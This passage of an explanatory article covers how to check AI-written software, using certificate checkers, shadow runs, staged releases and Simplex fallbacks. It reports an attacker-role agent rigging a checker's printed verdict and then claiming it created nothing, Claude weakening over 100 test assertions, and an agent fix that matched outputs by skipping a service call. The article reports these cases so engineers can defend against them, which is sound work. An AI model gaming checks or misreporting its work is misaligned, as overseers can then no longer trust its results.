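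A weak system can check a much stronger one, because the checker doesn't need to know how the solver found C or be able to find it as quickly. Freivalds' test is no more likely to pass a wrong answer from a more capable solver, unlike an older AI model reading a long argument. Shared failures are also much less of a concern, because the test checks the answer against the definition of a matrix product rather than against another program's answer.

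### Certificates for answers that are hard to inspect

Some answers are hard to check without supporting evidence. A route planner's route is easy to follow on a map, but the route alone doesn't show that no shorter one exists. To show this, the planner can also supply a *certificate*, which here is a number for each junction. The start gets 0, and no junction's number may exceed a neighbour's number plus the length of the road from that neighbour. Along any route from the start, the numbers then grow no faster than the distance travelled, so no route to the destination can be shorter than the destination's number. If the planner's route has exactly that length, it is the shortest.

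Solvers need certificates for the same reason. If a solver reports that some values satisfy a set of conditions, anyone can substitute the values and see. If it reports that no such values exist, there is nothing to substitute. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), a small example has four conditions on two true-or-false values:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x, or y
4. not x, or not y

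The certificate has two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail, so x must be true. Then condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 fails, so no values of x and y satisfy all the conditions. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search for them.

Many tasks have no such test. Nobody has an exact definition of a good summary, for example, so a checker has nothing to compare a summary with. Other tasks have exact answers but no known short certificate. A proof that a chess position is won for White may need a reply to every possible defence, which can be too long to read. This approach also doesn't cover compiler output in general, because a compiled program has to be right on every input, and checking that fully takes an equivalence proof.

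### AI-built checkers for untrusted solvers

Heimdall accepts a translation when the solver Z3 finds no counterexample, so a mistake in Z3 could let a bad translation through. Philipp found that Z3 wrongly reports no solution for some solvable problems about finite sets. Heimdall's formulas don't use finite sets, but an AI agent rewarded for passing a proof tool's checks could look for faults like this one.

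Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build checkers for the solvers' certificates. For most types of certificate, they built a slow reference checker, which the proof assistant Isabelle generated from a proved definition, and a fast version written in Rust with its own proof. The environment was set up to stop agents from changing a specification after its review.

Philipp then compared the two checkers for basic true-or-false problems on 14,555 cases, including about 3,200 that both should reject. They gave the same verdict every time, though the tests revealed six differences in how they read input files. The agents all used models from one family, and those writing the fast checkers could read the reference definitions. Agreement between the checkers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them, and the separate proofs are a better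 defence against shared mistakes.

The tests also exposed faults in established tools. One widely used checker read the number −010 as −8, because a leading zero can mark a number in base 8. It then accepted a proof that a solvable problem had no solution.

The most serious gap in the new checkers was that the proof covered the decision to accept or reject a certificate but not the code that prints the verdict. Philipp planted six faults in that code, and all six versions passed verification, including one that printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. After the agents extended the proof, verification caught all six, along with 17 similar faults.

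Even then, the proof didn't cover the few lines that print to the screen. An AI agent acting as an attacker changed them so that a setting outside the program could replace the printed verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. The altered checker passed verification and its tests. Philipp now locks those files and rejects any change to them.

A valid certificate can also prove something the user didn't ask about. One solver ignored commands that withdrew earlier conditions, then correctly proved that the full set of conditions had no solution. The verified checker accepted the proof, although the user had asked only about the conditions that remained. A checker therefore has to read the user's original question rather than the solver's version of it.

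People still have to decide whether the specification requires the right things. Philipp's specification for one checker requires every accepted certificate to be valid, but it doesn't require the checker to accept every valid certificate. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy it, and so would one that secretly rejected valid certificates on certain inputs.

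## Running old and new side by side in live service

A proof or an answer checker needs an exact definition of a correct answer, and most live services don't have one. Users also rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. In a *shadow run*, the replacement handles the same live requests as the reference, but users receive only the reference's answers. This can expose differences in the unwritten behaviour because the test inputs are the users' own requests.

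### How a shadow run works

For each request, the harness takes five steps:

1. Copy the request and any stored data that the two systems will read.
2. Let the reference answer the user as usual.
3. Run the replacement on the copy, and block anything that would affect the outside world, such as charging a card or sending an email.
4. Compare the results.
5. Log any difference, along with the time each system took.

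The code-hosting company GitHub built a library for this while rewriting the code that decides who can see and change each project. According to GitHub's *Scientist* (2016), switching every call to the new code once it was ready wouldn't have shown whether its answers matched the old code's. Tests weren't enough either, because a program's bugs eventually leave faulty records in its database. Users come to treat whatever the program does with those records as correct, and an engineer who doesn't know about a faulty record is unlikely to write a test for it.

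The Scientist library runs the old and new code in random order each time the site needs an answer, then returns the old code's result. If the new code crashes, the library logs the crash and hides it from the rest of the site. If both versions fail with the same error, the library counts that as a match. In one sample log entry, the old code denies a user access to a project and the new code grants it. The new code also takes twice as long, although it was supposed to replace a slow method.

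Scientist runs both versions before it returns a result, so every comparison slows the site down. GitHub therefore lets engineers compare only a percentage of calls, and recommends ending each experiment once it has served its purpose. A smaller sample takes longer to provide evidence. If a service handles ten million requests a day and compares 1% of them, it makes 100,000 comparisons a day. Even if none of those diverge, by the rule of three the full traffic could still contain up to 300 divergences a day.

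The harness could answer the user first and run the replacement afterwards, but the stored data may have changed by then. Suppose a customer books the last seat on a flight. The reference sells the seat, so the replacement then finds the flight full and refuses the booking. Giving the replacement a copy of the data from before the sale prevents this false alarm.

GitHub uses Scientist only for code that reads data, because a second version that also writes could corrupt the real records. For example, GitHub (2016) used it to compare an old and a new way of finding the Git commit that matches a revision number in Subversion, an older version-control system. To test code that writes, the harness can give the replacement a temporary copy of the data and compare what each version saves. If the harness just discarded the replacement's writes, a replacement that saved a new address and then read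 it back to print a label would get the old address and appear to be at fault.

### Anthropic's Messages API

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps send requests to Claude through the Messages API. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company replaced the Python version with one written in Rust. Traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024, and Rust needs much less processor time per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but the checking took months. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

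Anthropic argues that code for a live system can be easier to write than to check, because users depend on quirks that the tests don't cover. At one stage, the new version passed about 98% of the tests but matched the old one on only about a quarter of the production inputs the team compared.

These percentages measure different things. The first counts each test once, however common the situation it covers, and each test checks only what its author chose. The second counts real inputs, so one fault in a common feature can affect most of them. Suppose a replacement has a single fault, a wrong label on every reply that arrives in pieces. If 20 of 1,000 tests check that label, 98% of the tests pass. If three-quarters of customers' requests are for replies in pieces, only a quarter of the outputs match. The team therefore can't infer from a low match rate how many faults remain or how serious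 they are.

Claude had ported the tests as well as the code, and an audit found that it had also weakened more than 100 *assertions*, the individual checks inside a test. For example, an assertion that requires a particular error message is weaker if it accepts any error. Letting the author of a replacement edit its tests creates this risk. The old service was a better standard because porting the tests didn't change it.

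The team replayed one model response to both versions so that Claude's random variation would not affect the comparison. This also avoids running the model twice. But replaying a response can hide a mistake in the request the new version would have sent to the model, so a harness that does this should also compare the two versions' requests.

Customers' messages are private, so the team grouped the differences without reading customer text. A harness can do this by logging only the kind of difference, such as "field missing" or "number became text", and where in the reply it occurred. But two different faults can look the same in such a log, and an engineer can't open the original message to tell them apart.

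Teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences and wrote fixes. An engineer rejected one fix that made the new version's output match the old version's but skipped a call to another service. Such a call might record usage for billing, so the harness has to compare the calls each version makes as well as its replies.

This account comes from Anthropic, which also sells the model that did the work. The figures come from one service, so they are weak evidence of how often AI-written ports pass their tests but fail on real inputs.

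### Bun and its unchanged tests

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript, had an advantage that the Messages API lacked. Its tests were already written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both the old Zig version and the new Rust one. Sumner reports that the Linux suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions, and that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Sumner also checked that the tests were really running before merging the new code.

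Tests are much stronger evidence when the author of the replacement can't weaken them, but Bun's tests still missed some faults. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One of them involved an assertion containing a call that added a file to a list. In Zig, the code inside an assertion always runs, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds. The feature worked in debug builds and broke in the release builds that users would receive, so testers should run the harness on the build they plan to ship.

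Another regression came from a temporary value that Claude left in the code. It reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Only an unusually large test would have found this.

Bun runs on other people's computers, so its developers couldn't copy live requests as Anthropic could. Instead, they released the Rust port in stages. Sumner merged the code, which had taken 11 days to write, on 14 May 2026. Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, included the port in Claude Code from 17 June. Willison (2026) checked a personal copy of Claude Code in July and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet, which supports Sumner's account. Other users could try a preview version before the stable release, which Bun (2026) announced on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

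### Releasing the replacement in stages

A shadow run doesn't show what happens after a user receives the replacement's answer. Suppose each version of a website gives users a token when they log in and expects it back with every later request. During the shadow run, users have only the old version's tokens, so the run doesn't test whether the new version accepts the tokens it issues.

The next stage is to let the replacement serve a small share of users, which engineers call a *canary release*. This limits the damage from a fault. If the replacement gets one request in 10,000 wrong, it will give 1,000 wrong answers a day when it handles all ten million daily requests, but only about ten when it handles 1% of them. However, rare faults take longer to appear. At 1% of the traffic, a fault that affects one request in a million would turn up about once every ten days. It's better to choose the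 1% by user than by request, because a user who keeps switching between systems may run into problems that neither system has alone.

Engineers can keep comparing the two systems during this stage by swapping their roles, so that the replacement answers the user and the reference runs in the shadow. They can then increase the replacement's share of requests in steps, and stop if the rate of divergences, errors or complaints rises.

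They also need a quick way back to the old system. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models from many companies, has one in its new Rust version. Customers turn on the Rust code for one model at a time, and a request goes back to the old Python code if the Rust code produces any error. Each reply from the Rust code carries a label, so customers can tell which version produced it.

Automatic return protects users from crashes but not from wrong answers, because a wrong answer doesn't raise an error. Automatic return can also hide faults. If the new code fails on every tenth request and the old code takes over, users may notice only a slight delay, so engineers should count these returns and treat them as failures of the replacement. Requests that change data need more care. If the new code charges a card and then crashes, sending the request to the old code could charge the customer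 again. A common protection is to give each payment a unique number and refuse to process the same number twice.

The team also has to be able to switch back to the old system as the replacement takes over. If the replacement uses 70% less processor time and the team has removed the spare machines, the old system will need more than three times the remaining capacity to handle the same traffic. It must also be able to read any data the replacement has saved.

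### When to retire the reference

The last step with Scientist is to delete the old code and the comparison. If an AI agent later edits the replacement, there is no longer a running reference to reveal mistakes in the edit.

While the reference stays in service, somebody has to fix its security flaws and pay for the machines it runs on. Whenever the service gains a feature, the team must either build it twice or leave it out of the comparison. Such gaps can appear quickly. By its first stable release, Bun's new version could run Playwright, a tool for testing websites, and the old version couldn't, so there was no old result to compare.

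Before retiring the old system, the team should compare it with the replacement through rare events such as month-end payroll and year-end tax forms, or test these early with copied data and a simulated clock. It should also check that no one still depends on a feature the replacement leaves out.

Instead of deleting the old system or keeping it in service, the team can save a working copy that takes no live requests, along with a varied set of inputs. After each major edit, they can compare the two systems on those inputs with the new features turned off. This takes fewer resources than keeping the old system in service. Saved answers take even fewer, but they don't cover new inputs. Both the copy and the saved answers become less useful as the service moves away from its old behaviour.

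### Letting the old system take over

Some old systems are too limited to serve as a standard for how a replacement should behave, but good enough to take over when something goes wrong. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a design for this called *Simplex*. According to Crenshaw (2008), Simplex combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct, but they can't prove the same of a complicated fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. If it finishes on time and a simple check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, the system runs bubble sort. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons,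 while bubble sort can take up to 499,500. The result is always correct, however faulty the fast program is, and the longest possible wait is the time limit plus the time for the check and bubble sort.

Machine controllers are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the machine would still be safe after carrying out the command. It has three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge.

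The monitor must hand control to the simple controller before the machine reaches its limits. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo compares waiting until the limit to braking just before a car hits a wall. The simple controller can rescue the machine only from certain states, which make up the *recovery region*, so the monitor must switch while the machine is still inside it.

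Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The complex controller can steer, save fuel and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². From speed v, braking at a rate a takes a distance of:

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the complex controller might accelerate for a tenth of a second before the next check. The car would travel about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over control if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away. Beyond that distance, it can let the complex controller do anything for the next tenth of a second.

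Real machines have many measurements instead of two. Let x be a list of how far each measurement is from its target. Sha's method looks for a table of numbers P that defines a region:

xᵀPx ≤ 1

The expression on the left equals zero at the target and grows as the machine moves away from it. Engineers choose P so that its value keeps falling whenever the simple controller is running the machine. A machine that starts inside the region then stays inside it and returns to its target. The region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, and engineers look for the largest one that fits within the machine's safe limits. This method works for machines whose behaviour follows linear or piecewise linear equations.

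### Why Simplex needs less from the old system

The car's simple controller can only brake, so its outputs would almost always differ from the complex controller's. That makes it unsuitable as a reference for comparing outputs, but in Simplex the outputs don't have to match. The simple controller can be slow, uncomfortable or wasteful, as long as it can bring the machine to safety from anywhere in the recovery region.

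The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its second controller used methods from the 747 that engineers had relied on for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the aircraft, when flown by the normal controller, should stay within the conditions in which the second controller can keep it stable.

Sha also argued that a simple, reliable core is a better use of a limited budget than several complex versions. In a model from Foo's slides, with the time scale fixed, a program of complexity C that receives development effort E works with this probability:

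R = e^(−C/E)

With a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10, one program works about 90% of the time. If three teams split that effort equally, each program works 74% of the time. Even if the programs fail independently, a majority is right only 83% of the time (3R² − 2R³, where R is the reliability of each program). A program with a tenth of the complexity needs an effort of only 1 to reach 90%. The formula relating reliability to complexity and effort is assumed, not measured, but it shows why dividing a budget between versions can make a system less reliable.

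Simplex relies on the old system for little, but it needs more certainty about that little than output comparison does. Sha requires that faults in the complex controller can't damage the simple one or the monitor, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design accounts for. Output comparison can tolerate an occasional wrong answer from the reference because somebody investigates the divergence later. If the simple controller fails when it takes over, the harm may be done before anyone can investigate.

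The recovery region can be wrong too. Foo notes that for some machines, such as chemical plants, engineers have no precise equations and may need to find the region by experiment. Physical damage can also change how the machine behaves, a problem that *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) aims to solve. If worn brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor that still waits until 43.2 metres will hand over control too late, even though both controllers work as designed.

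### Where no safe fallback exists

Simplex needs a safe state and enough time to reach it. Sometimes not acting is safe enough. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The pump can't control when a patient presses the button, but it can withhold a dose that would take the total above a safe limit.

Refusing to act when the two systems disagree isn't safe if people depend on the service. A ventilator that stops because its two controllers disagree may kill the patient. The old system may also be unable to take over if the workload has grown. If a new program schedules ten times as many trains as the old one could handle, switching back during the morning rush will leave most of them without a schedule.

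Switching back to the old system can't undo some mistakes. If a new payment program sends money to a criminal, restoring the old one won't get it back. A miscompiled program may be running in thousands of cars before anybody notices. In these cases a check has to stop the wrong output before anyone uses it.
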